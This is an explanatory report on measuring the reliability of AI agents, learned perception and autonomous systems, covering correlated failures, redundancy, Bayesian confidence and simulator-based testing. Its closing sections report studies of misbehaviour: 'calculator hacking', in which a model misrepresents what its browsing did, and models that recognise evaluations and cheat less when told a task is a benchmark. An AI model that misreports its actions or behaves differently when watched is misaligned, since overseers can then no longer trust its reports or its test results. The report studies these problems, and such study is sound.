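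*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that, in general, when attempts share a condition that varies, such as task difficulty, pass^k is at least as high as the average suggests and pass@k is no higher than it suggests. Using different AI models for the attempts doesn't guarantee independence, since models can share errors.

The effect is large in practice. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites τ-bench results in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks and had a 25% chance of succeeding in all eight attempts. (The paper labels the second figure pass@8, but it is pass^8.) If the tasks had been equally difficult and the attempts independent, the chance of eight successes would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. METR found a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the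 tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. The tasks take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten openly available models attempted each task six times, three with an ordinary ReAct loop and three with an added notebook for the agent's observations. This produced 23,392 usable runs.

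In the ordinary loop, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 59.8% on longer ones, then to 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. It was 52.1% on the longest tasks. The decline varied widely by type of work. The next table gives the average score with partial credit for completed subtasks.

| Type of work | Under 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
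| Software engineering | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how much an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25. Results on short tasks can also be a poor guide to results on long ones. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B completed about the same share of the shortest tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but Qwen3 completed only 34.3% of the longest tasks and Llama completed 54.5%.

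Khanal and colleagues conclude that success rates fall faster with task length than they would under a constant failure rate, because one error makes further errors more likely. For Qwen3 30B, they calculate that a constant rate would give 33% success on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, but they observed 22.2%. Their calculation treats these tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, although they take people at least six times as long. Using six instead of four lowers the prediction to 19%, slightly below the observed rate.

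Their explanation also has a mathematical problem. If each of ten steps fails 10% of the time independently, the agent succeeds 35% of the time. If the errors always occur together, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, because the errors are concentrated in a few runs. For success to fall faster than it does with independent errors, the error rate itself has to rise. It may well have risen, because the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. This suggests that the longest tasks were harder from the start.

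The notebook never improved the average score on long tasks, and it clearly lowered the scores of some models. Khanal and colleagues also report that some of the best models had the most "meltdowns". DeepSeek V3 had one in 19% of the longest tasks. They detect a meltdown from the variety of tools an agent uses in five successive calls, and their threshold amounts to at least four different tools. A competent agent might use that many when it searches, reads, edits and then tests a file, so the measure may count some sensible behaviour as a meltdown.

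### Different kinds of work at OpenAI

Company records show similar differences. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on its own researchers' use of agents, estimates that the share of tasks agents completed rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Since the longer tasks take about twice as long, a constant failure rate would result in agents completing only 0.23² = 5% of them in March and 0.46² = 21% in October. The estimates are much higher in both months, as they would be if the failure rate fell during a task or if the tasks varied in difficulty.

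The overall success rate combines widely different rates for different types of task. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, also gives rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training and evaluation environments. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories and lists success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

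With differences this large, a change in the operational profile can raise the average even if the agents have not improved. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved, so part of the rise since March could come from a different mix of tasks.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such company data to argue that METR's benchmark greatly overstates the length of research tasks that agents can handle in real work. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks does fall far short of a 50% success rate on tasks that take a work week. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because they are self-contained and a program can score them.

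### Memory, recovery and updates

An agent's next action can depend on everything in its context, but a Markov chain keeps only the current state. Suppose half of an agent's runs begin with a misreading of the request and then have a 10% chance of failing at each step, while the other half never fail. All the runs look alike in the log. The average failure rate at the first step is 5%, and a chain that kept this rate would predict 8% survival after 50 steps, when the true figure is just over 50%. A chain could also overestimate survival if an agent became less reliable as its context filled up.

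TraceToChain's second check can detect some of this hidden memory. On 15 sets of artificial runs in which the next state depended on the previous two, it detected the problem every time, while the comparison of success times never did. But it looks back only one extra step, so it could miss the effect of a misunderstanding 30 steps earlier. Engineers can add features that separate such runs, or use a hidden Markov model, which allows for states not recorded in the log. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* advises against using a chain that fails either check.

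Recovery from mistakes is a stronger objection to the constant-rate model than to the chain, because the chain can include a path from an error back to normal work. That path is useful only if the log records the error. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two agents that each had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. Their reviews identified many of the problems that experts later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. If a log labelled those steps "review" and "revision", the chain would treat them as recovery. Two runs are too few to show how common this is.

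Model updates are harder to deal with than new tools, because a new tool may change only one row of the chain, while a new language model can change every row. At OpenAI, the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. Developers can refit the chain with new runs, as long as the agent doesn't recognise the test and behave differently. With 200 runs, they could measure a success rate of 80% to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to notice a serious decline.

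Two hundred runs are far too few to estimate the risk of rare, harmful actions, such as deleting a customer's records, which may never appear in the logs. TraceToChain avoids probabilities of zero by adding one imaginary observation to every possible transition. In a chain with five working states, a failure that never occurred in 1,000 visits to a state therefore gets a probability of 1 in 1,007. That number comes from the added observations and would be the same whether the true risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

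## Whether failures are independent

Almost every calculation so far multiplies probabilities, which is correct only if the errors are independent. The rule for failure-free trials multiplies the chances of n clean runs, and the TaxiNet model multiplies the chances of misjudging position and heading. But errors often share a cause, such as bad light, and whether a shared cause makes the system more or less dangerous depends on its design.

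Suppose a system meets good and bad conditions equally often. Its probability of error per step is 0.001 in good conditions and 0.1 in bad ones, or 0.0505 on average. If a single error causes a failure and conditions change at random at every step, a 20-step run fails with probability 1 − 0.9495²⁰ = 0.645. If the same conditions last for the whole run, runs in good conditions fail with probability 0.020 and runs in bad conditions with probability 0.878, for an average of 0.449. An engineer who assumed independence would overstate the risk by more than 40%.

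The system could instead have two channels, such as two cameras with a network each, and fail only if both err at the same step. Multiplying their average error rates understates the risk if both channels face the same conditions, as with the dressing robot's arm and monitor. The product is 0.0505² = 0.00255 per step, but the correct failure probability is (0.001² + 0.1²) / 2 = 0.0050.

The table gives the results for whole runs. It includes a single channel that, rather like the taxiing aircraft, recovers from one error but not from two in a row.

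| What makes a 20-step run fail | Conditions change at every step | Conditions last the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| One error in a single channel | 0.645 | 0.449 |
| Two errors in a row in a single channel | 0.045 | 0.081 |
| Two channels err together, each in its own conditions | 0.050 | 0.047 |
| Two channels err together, in shared conditions | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Clustering lowers the risk when any single error is fatal, and raises it when a failure takes two errors close together.

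### Why separate channels fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived the general result for redundant channels in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. They were studying N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from the same specification and the system compares the outputs or takes a vote.

Let d(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Eckhardt and Lee call this function the intensity of coincident errors, and it amounts to the difficulty of the input. The teams work separately, so two programs both fail on x with probability d(x)². To get the probability for a random input, average d² over the operational profile. The variance of d is the average of d² minus the square of d's average, so

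average of d² = (average of d)² + variance of d.

The first term on the right is the value under independence. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the two-channel example, the variance is 0.0495² = 0.00245, which is the difference between 0.00255 and 0.0050.

For rare failures, the variance can be much larger than the first term. Suppose one input in 1,000 makes a tenth of programs fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. On average, a program then fails on one input in 10,000, and two programs fail together on one in 100,000, a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

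Eckhardt and Lee also give a condition under which several versions are better than one. If each of three programs has probability d of failing on an input, a majority vote fails on it with probability 3d² − 2d³, which is greater than d when d is above one half. If d is 0.6 for 1% of inputs and zero for the rest, a single program fails on 0.60% of inputs and the vote fails on 0.65%.

Teams that use different methods may find different inputs difficult. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the analysis to this case and finds that diverse methods make simultaneous failures less likely. The variance becomes a covariance between the two methods' difficulties, which can be negative. Suppose one sensor errs with probability 0.1 in the dark and 0.001 in daylight, and another has these probabilities reversed. They err together with probability 0.0001 in either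 light. If darkness and daylight are equally common, that is about 25 times less often than independence predicts.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately but from the same specification, wrote 27 programs to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random acceptance tests, because a common set could have filtered out shared faults.

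Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program. Twenty-three programs, including six that never failed, were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the other four were correct on more than 99%. On some inputs, eight programs failed at once. If the programs failed independently, this would happen less than once in a quadrillion tests, even at the highest failure rates those figures allow. In a passage that the engineer Ganssle quotes, Knight and Leveson reject the model of independent errors for this problem at the 99% confidence level.

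When Knight and Leveson asked the students in a questionnaire which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which may explain why their programs failed on the same inputs. The result also weakens a common argument for testing software by running two versions on many inputs and treating agreement as proof of a correct answer, because this method misses faults that both versions share.

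Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* responded that some of them had described it inaccurately. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and other problems might produce fewer shared failures. Even so, one counterexample is enough to show that separate development does not guarantee independence. Redundancy can still be useful, because two channels can fail together far less often than either fails alone.

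Cost used to be the other main obstacle, because N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with language models that write many versions cheaply. If one model writes them all, Eckhardt and Lee's formula fits closely, where d(x) is the share of the model's programs that fail on x. Engineers could estimate d(x) by generating a few hundred programs, which no one could afford with human teams. The estimate would not cover mistakes in the specification, which every version would inherit.

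### Shared errors among learned models

Neural networks can also fail together because developers often train them on the same data. Machida (2019), in *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, measured the overlap in errors among three kinds of image classifier trained on the same images: a convolutional neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and a support vector machine (which separates classes with a boundary). The table compares the measured overlaps with those expected from each classifier's error count if the errors were independent.

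| Number of images misread | Handwritten digits (10,000) | Traffic signs (2,520) |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 109 | 130 |
| Random forest | 293 | 373 |
| Support vector machine | 296 | 294 |
| All three, if independent | 0.1 | 2 |
| All three, observed | 66 | 86 |
| At least two of three, if independent | 15 | 73 |
| At least two of three, observed | 193 | 230 |

If the classifiers failed independently, a majority vote on the digits would be right 99.85% of the time. With the measured overlaps, the figure is 98.07%, which is worse than the neural network alone at 98.91%. The two weaker classifiers often outvoted the best one, and they made many of the same mistakes.

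Giving one network several versions of an image takes fewer resources than training more networks. But when Machida added noise to the digits, a neural network that had misread 109 of the original images still misread 93 of them. Rotating the digits by 20 degrees reduced this to 76, but raised the network's total errors to 691.

These are small classifiers on easy tasks, so the exact overlaps are a poor guide to those in a modern driving system. But they do show that using different algorithms is not enough to justify multiplying error rates.

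### Tsukuba's model of two networks and two images

Machida, of the University of Tsukuba, also built a reliability model for such designs. The Laboratory for System Dependability's *N-version Machine Learning System* gives the example of a car that reads traffic lights with two cameras and two networks. The system makes an error only if both readings are wrong.

*N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems* (Machida, 2019) describes the overlap with two numbers. Let f₁ and f₂ be the networks' error rates, with f₁ no larger than f₂. Then α is the share of the first network's errors that the second network also makes on the same image, and β is the probability that the first network misreads the second camera's image, given that it misread the first camera's. Two networks that see one image both err with probability αf₁, and one network that sees two images errs on both with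 probability βf₁. For two networks with an image each, the probability is

f₁ × [βα + (1 − β)(f₂ − αf₁) / (1 − f₁)].

The first term in the brackets covers second images that the first network would also misread, and the second term covers those it would read correctly.

With error rates of 0.2, α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the three designs have error probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.055, compared with 0.04 for independent readings. Using both kinds of diversity is best here, and the University of Tsukuba calls it the most stable choice under generally assumed conditions in a notice about later work by Machida. It is not best when the networks never misread the same image (α = 0), because giving both networks one image then removes every joint error, while giving them separate images leaves an error probability of 0.03.

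The formula assumes that once we know whether the first network would err on the second image, the first image gives no more information about the second network. Fog in front of both cameras could break that assumption. In a talk, Machida (2025) says that independence does not hold in practice and replaces α with two conditional probabilities, one for each case. Testers can measure both, but only by running the two networks on paired images.

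The system also has to respond when its readings disagree. In the example with an error probability of 0.055, exactly one reading is wrong 29% of the time. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when two programs disagreed. A car in fast traffic has no equally simple safe response.

### When the tests may be correlated

A run of bright days or easy routes can make an operating record overstate a system's reliability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, by Salako and Zhao, extends conservative Bayesian inference to include doubt about whether trials are independent. Their model has two unknowns, the overall probability of failure x and the probability λ that a failure is followed by another failure. Trials are independent if λ equals x, but if λ is larger, both failures and successes cluster.

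In the extreme case of λ = 1, every trial has the same outcome as the first. The probability of seeing no failures is then 1 − x however many trials are run, so successes after the first trial add no information about x.

Take the earlier assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 trials and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 1,000. Suppose this assessor also gives a probability q to positive correlation and rules out negative correlation. The worst case puts all of q on a system just above the claimed bound with λ = 1. With the earlier symbols, the confidence after n clean trials is

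θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − q)(1 − b)ⁿ + q(1 − b)].

| Clean trials | Confidence if trials are certainly independent | Confidence with q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 4,500 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | 81.8% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 37.8% |

If failures are independent, a system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has less than a 1% chance of completing 50,000 trials without a failure. But such a record is normal when the tests are all easy or failures go undetected.

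Confidence falls partly because the assessor has stated so little about their beliefs. Someone who also believed that the good system probably fails far less than once in 10,000 trials would lose confidence more slowly. If the good system might have no faults, so that ε is zero, confidence never falls and levels off at 98.9%. This assumption suits a simple reactor protection system better than a car with learned perception.

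Even a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken the reliability claim they support. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support a 99% confidence bound of 4.7 failures per 100,000 trials if the tests are independent. With a 0.35% belief that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to one failure in ten trials, about 2,100 times higher.

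A few failures can help build confidence, because a record that contains both failures and successes can't come from a system whose outcomes never change. Confidence can then rise towards certainty again as successful trials accumulate, but each extra failure greatly increases the number of trials required.

In the model, the outcome of each trial depends only on the previous trial, and the kind of dependence stays the same throughout. Neither assumption would hold for a car that drives through a week of good weather and then a storm.

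### Errors that spread between modules

Modules that work in sequence can fail together because one passes its errors to the next. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often this happens in an autonomous car's perception system. One module detects objects in camera images, another detects them in laser scans, and a third combines the results to locate each object.

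They model the third module's error rate at time t as

λ₀ + the sum of αe^(−β(t − tⱼ)) over all earlier upstream errors.

Here λ₀ is the rate of the module's own errors, and tⱼ is the time of an upstream error. Each upstream error raises the rate by α, and β sets how fast the effect fades. (These symbols are unrelated to Machida's.) Each pair of connected modules has its own α and β.

Error logs don't record which errors came from upstream, so the fitting method estimates the probability that each error began in the module itself, re-estimates the rates from those probabilities, and repeats both steps. To save computing time, it splits the record into windows and ignores any influence between windows.

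Pan and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with known error rates. The downstream module made 0.5 errors of its own per unit of time, and two upstream modules made 0.2 each. Each upstream error triggered an average of 0.3 downstream errors, so about 19% of the downstream errors came from upstream. On records 5,000 units long, using 100 windows was about as accurate as the full method. With 500 windows, the estimate of downstream errors triggered per upstream error fell to 0.25, and the estimate of the downstream module's own error rate rose to 0.533, because the method counted some inherited errors as new ones.

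For the main test, they injected detection errors into a driving simulator at rates based on published results for bad weather. In snow, for example, the camera detector missed objects with probability 0.40 and the laser detector with probability 0.25. They simulated seven scenarios 30 times each, fitted the model to the first 180 seconds of each run, and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20 seconds.

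The model that included error propagation had the lowest average prediction error in every scenario. Its advantage over standard models that ignore propagation was small when errors occurred throughout the run. It was clearly better when bad weather came and went, which is when a constant or smoothly changing error rate fits worst.

The model adds the effects of upstream errors, so it can't represent a module that can handle a mistake by either detector alone but fails when both miss the same object. It also assumes that the two detectors err independently once the weather is known. The experiment couldn't test this assumption because the researchers injected the detection errors at random. They have not yet applied the method to records from real vehicles.

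### Evidence that would justify multiplying

Engineers don't always need to assume independence. If any one error is enough to cause a failure, the probability of failure is at most the sum of the separate error probabilities, however the errors are related. For 20 steps with an average error probability of 0.0001, the sum is 0.002 and independence would give 0.001998, so the assumption makes little difference when errors are this rare.

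Where independence matters, testers have to record errors together. For errors over time, they can compare the error rate just after an error with the overall rate. In the opening example with lasting conditions, the rate after an error is 0.099 instead of 0.0505, and about 200 observed errors would usually be enough to detect the difference. For two channels, testers can run both on the same inputs and count joint errors. If the joint error rate matches the product of the channels' separate rates within each condition, such as bright or dark images, engineers can multiply those rates within conditions.

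Independence is harder to test when the channels are very reliable. If each of two channels fails once in 10,000 inputs, independence predicts a joint failure once in 100 million. Confirming that by counting would take about 300 million inputs without a joint failure, as many as testing the whole system would require. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the highest reliability levels, and that subjective arguments are too weak to do so.

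Design arguments, such as the use of sensors with different physical weaknesses, are still a reason to expect less overlap between failures, but they can leave out causes outside the components. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triple-redundant system.

Testers can often support a weaker claim. Three million inputs would produce about 300 failures of the first channel. If the second channel works on all 300 of those inputs, testers can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 1% of the inputs that defeat the first. The joint failure rate is then below about one in a million. That limit is 100 times the rate expected if the channels failed independently, but still only a hundredth of the rate for one channel alone.

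## Whether test data and simulators represent real use

Testers who run two channels on the same inputs learn how the channels' failures combine on those inputs. The result applies to real operation only if the inputs resemble the ones the system will meet there. Much of the evidence in the earlier calculations came from other sources, such as stored photographs, a simulator or a benchmark. Such evidence can mislead if the mix of situations in the tests differs from the mix in real operation, or if the system behaves differently in a test than it would in the same situation in real operation.

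### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

In their paper on scenario-based testing, Zhao and colleagues compare two ways of testing autonomous cars. In mile-based testing, the car meets each type of situation as often as it occurs in real traffic. In scenario-based testing, engineers list types of situation and run some tests of each. These tests don't reflect how common each type is, so the engineers still have to weight each type's failure rate by its share of real driving, as Dong and colleagues did for a classifier's inputs.

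In an invented example, engineers run 1,000 tests of each of three types and count near misses:

| Scenario | Share of real driving | Near misses in 1,000 tests | Contribution per 1,000 real scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 94% | 1 | 0.94 |
| Turning across traffic | 5% | 4 | 0.20 |
| Pedestrian stepping out between parked cars | 1% | 40 | 0.40 |

The tests produced 45 near misses in 3,000 runs, or 15 per 1,000. The estimate for real driving is 1.54 per 1,000, about a tenth of that. If the developer fixes the pedestrian problem completely, near misses in the tests fall by 89%, but the estimated rate in use falls by only 26%.

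The equal split of tests also makes the estimate imprecise. One near miss in 1,000 tests is compatible with a true rate from 0.03 to 5.6 per 1,000. Since following another car makes up 94% of driving, the overall rate could be nearly four times the estimate. The engineers would learn most from more tests of this scenario. They also need good figures for each scenario's share of driving, which Zhao and colleagues list as an open problem because new roads and roadworks keep changing the shares.

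### Which kind of testing leaves a safer car

Tests also help engineers to find faults and repair them. Zhao and colleagues adapt an older model of software testing in which the car has a single fault that causes failure in a share q of real situations. If a test triggers the fault, engineers remove it without introducing another. After t tests drawn at random from real driving, the expected failure probability is

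q(1 − q)ᵗ,

which is q times the chance that no test triggered the fault. In scenario-based testing, let dᵢ be the chance that a test of type i triggers the fault, and tᵢ the number of such tests. The expected failure probability is then

q × (1 − d₁)^t₁ × (1 − d₂)^t₂ × … × (1 − dₙ)^tₙ.

Suppose engineers divide 1,000 tests equally among 20 types of scenario, and a fault affects 2% of situations of one type. The 50 tests of that type have a 64% chance of triggering the fault. If the type makes up 1% of real driving, 1,000 tests drawn at random from real driving would include about ten of that type and have an 18% chance of triggering the fault. If it makes up 30%, the chance rises to 99.8%. The two methods are about equally likely to trigger the fault when the type makes up 5% of real driving.

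Some faults, such as a general weakness in perception, can occur in every type of scenario. Scenario-based testing is better than ordinary driving at finding these faults only if its tests trigger them more often. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better.

### Comparing a simulator with the road

Developers typically run scenario tests in simulation, and the simulated failure rate may differ from the real one. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure they call risk estimation fidelity. A simulator passes if its estimated failure rate is within a chosen tolerance of the rate estimated from real tests, with a chosen level of confidence.

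In their example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.034 × 0.966 / 500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775 / 2,000) = 0.0088.

If the difference follows a normal distribution, the probability that it is within 2 percentage points is about 83%. This is below the required 95%, so the simulator fails. Doubling the number of simulated scenarios raises the probability to 91%. An improved simulator, with 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios, just passes. The engineers then simulate 50,000 scenarios and get a 95% interval of 2.69% to 2.98% for the simulated near-miss rate.

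That narrow interval applies only to the simulator. The only evidence about the road is still the original 500 scenarios, whose interval runs from about 1.8% to 5.0%. The tolerance of 2 percentage points is also more than half the rate itself.

The comparison is almost worthless for rare failures. If a car crashes once in a million scenarios, neither 500 real scenarios nor 2,000 simulated ones are likely to include a crash. Both estimated rates would then be zero, so even a simulator that could never produce a crash would pass. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and development. They add that real and simulated failures can be quite different even when their rates are equal, and that missing a real hazard is worse than simulating one that never occurs.

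### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Real trials can also correct a simulator's results. In a method called SureSim, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a robot in a small number of real situations and reproduce each of them in simulation. Let Y be the robot's real score in a situation and f its simulated score. Since Y = f + (Y − f), the averages satisfy

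average of Y = average of f + average of (Y − f).

Simulation is cheap, so testers can estimate the average of f from a large number M of simulated runs. They need real trials only for the correction, which they estimate from n pairs. The combined estimate is

(1/M) × (sum of f over all simulated runs) + (1/n) × (sum of Y − f over the pairs).

Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of several thousand simulated runs. On 100 paired trials, it succeeds 88% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. The correction is 80 − 88 = −8 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 90 − 8 = 82%. This is higher than the 80% from the real trials because those 100 situations were harder than average for the simulated robot, and probably for the real one too.

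The estimate is correct on average even if the simulator is poor, because any constant bias raises one term and lowers the other by the same amount. Its precision depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. If the robot never succeeded in reality after failing in simulation, Y − f would be −1 for 8 pairs and 0 for the other 92, so its variance would be 0.08 − 0.08² = 0.0736. Ignoring the small uncertainty in the 0.90, the standard error would be 0.027, compared with 0.040 for the 100 real trials alone. Testers without a simulator would need about 217 real trials for the same precision.

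If simulated successes had no relation to real ones, the variance of Y − f would be 0.16 + 0.1056 = 0.2656. The standard error would rise to 0.052, and testers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator.

### What paired trials saved in practice

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a robot arm that picked up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made digital models of about 120 objects, each from a single photograph. They then tested how well one controller, which had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, handled other objects. With 60 objects tested both on the robot and in simulation, and 700 more tested only in simulation, the 90% interval for the controller's average score was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. SureSim reached the narrower interval with over 25% fewer real objects than real trials alone would have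 needed.

The saving was over 20% for π₀, a general-purpose robot model that the researchers had adapted to the task using examples of seven objects. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72 for the first controller and 0.59 for π₀.

SureSim did not help when the researchers left out the hardest of π₀'s four starting positions. The correlation between simulated and real results fell to about −0.05, and the intervals were no narrower than those from real trials alone. Apparently, much of the earlier agreement came from the robot doing worse at the hard position in simulation and in reality. A simulator can therefore distinguish hard conditions from easy ones without predicting how trials will go within the easy ones.

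The method's proof assumes that all the situations come from the same distribution. The extra simulated objects came from digital libraries, filtered to resemble the real ones, so the experiment met this condition only approximately.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, multiply the simulated scores by a factor β, which lets testers give less weight to a weak simulator. With n pairs, k additional simulated runs and the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

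(Var(Y) / n) × (1 − ρ² × k / (k + n)),

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated scores. A simulator with no correlation then does no harm, at least if testers know the best β.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, applied this to 138 paired driving events at intersections and 781 additional simulations. For the distance to the nearest vehicle, the variance fell by 82.9%, which made the interval less than half as wide. Real driving alone would have needed 807 events for the same precision. The reductions for lane position and curved roads ranged from 69.5% to 81.7%. Even a perfect simulator could not have reduced the variance at intersections by more than 85%, because k / (k + n) was 0.85.

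The conditions were unusually favourable. The simulator reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, the same driving software produced both sets of results, and the correlations were above 0.9. Distance and lane position can also be measured on every drive, whereas crashes are very rare. Luo and colleagues limit their method to averages and leave extreme events to future work. They also assume that the collected events are a random sample of real use, although developers often prefer to collect interesting or dangerous ones.

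Results were much weaker for a four-legged robot. The correlation between its real and simulated errors in following speed commands was 0.07, and simulation reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a model to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62 but used 50 of the 200 pairs for training, and the variance was still only 6% lower than with real tests alone. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, about 6% more real tests would have achieved the same reduction. Luo and colleagues put the figure at 38%, which appears to leave out the pairs used for training.

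### Failures that the simulator misses

Suppose 100 paired real and simulated trials reveal no failure that the simulation missed. By the rule for failure-free trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such failures is still about 3%. A million more simulated runs would not change this bound. To reduce it to one in a million, testers would need about three million paired trials without a missed failure, as many as they would need without a simulator. Importance sampling doesn't remove this limit, because it only makes failures more common if the simulator can produce them.

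A simple error calculation can hide this. If all 100 pairs agree exactly, the correction and its calculated standard error are both zero, which makes the simulator look perfect. SureSim uses intervals that remain valid for small samples, but these too are wide when there are few real trials.

Testers can get a tighter bound for a danger they know about. If sharp cut-ins occur once in 10,000 runs, and testers find no missed failures in 100 paired cut-ins on a test track, then missed failures during cut-ins add at most about three in a million to the overall failure probability. The bound doesn't cover dangers that nobody thought to test on the track.

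### When places, weather, users or software change

Tests may stop representing real use as conditions or the system change. If the car in the three-scenario example moves to a district where pedestrians step out in 5% of situations and following another car falls to 90%, the near-miss rate doubles from 1.54 to 3.1 per 1,000, even though the car handles each scenario as well as before. Snow could instead raise the failure rate within every scenario, and tests on dry roads can't show by how much. A software update can have the same effect.

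*Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (Seif, Sonanis and colleagues, 2024) describes how this affects the US Department of Defense. Different organisations carry out contractor, developmental and operational testing, each with its own goals and degree of realism. AI systems can change between these stages, so problems may appear late. Security rules can also prevent the government from sharing its mission data with the developer. Seif and colleagues want testers to combine evidence from all stages and make early tests more realistic.

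In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much changes in use matter for language models. They took random conversations that people had had with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They counted cases of 20 kinds of misbehaviour to forecast how often each would occur, then compared the forecasts with real rates after release. Because the conversations were a random sample of real traffic, each kind of request appeared in proportion to its real frequency, at least for the earlier model's users.

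When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue.

Williams and colleagues' worst forecast was for calculator hacking, their term for a model using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the real service. Without those differences, changes in people's conversations would have caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5.

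That result covers successive models in one product, whose users probably did not change much. With public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Williams and colleagues warn that their method may not work for a model with substantially new abilities, because people would ask it for different things.

### AI models that recognise a test

Drawing test cases at random from real use works only if the system would respond to each case the same way outside the test. A language model can respond to signs that it is being tested, and the testing team may not know that it has left such signs. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the records from each of six groups of standard tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. Most of the tests were recognisable from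 obvious features such as exam-style questions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activations of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and ordinary ones.

Evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test behave differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when models write that they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. Other experiments found large effects.

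- A short experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a task that tempts a model to cheat. Adding one line that called the task part of a behaviour benchmark cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate hardly moved, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative.
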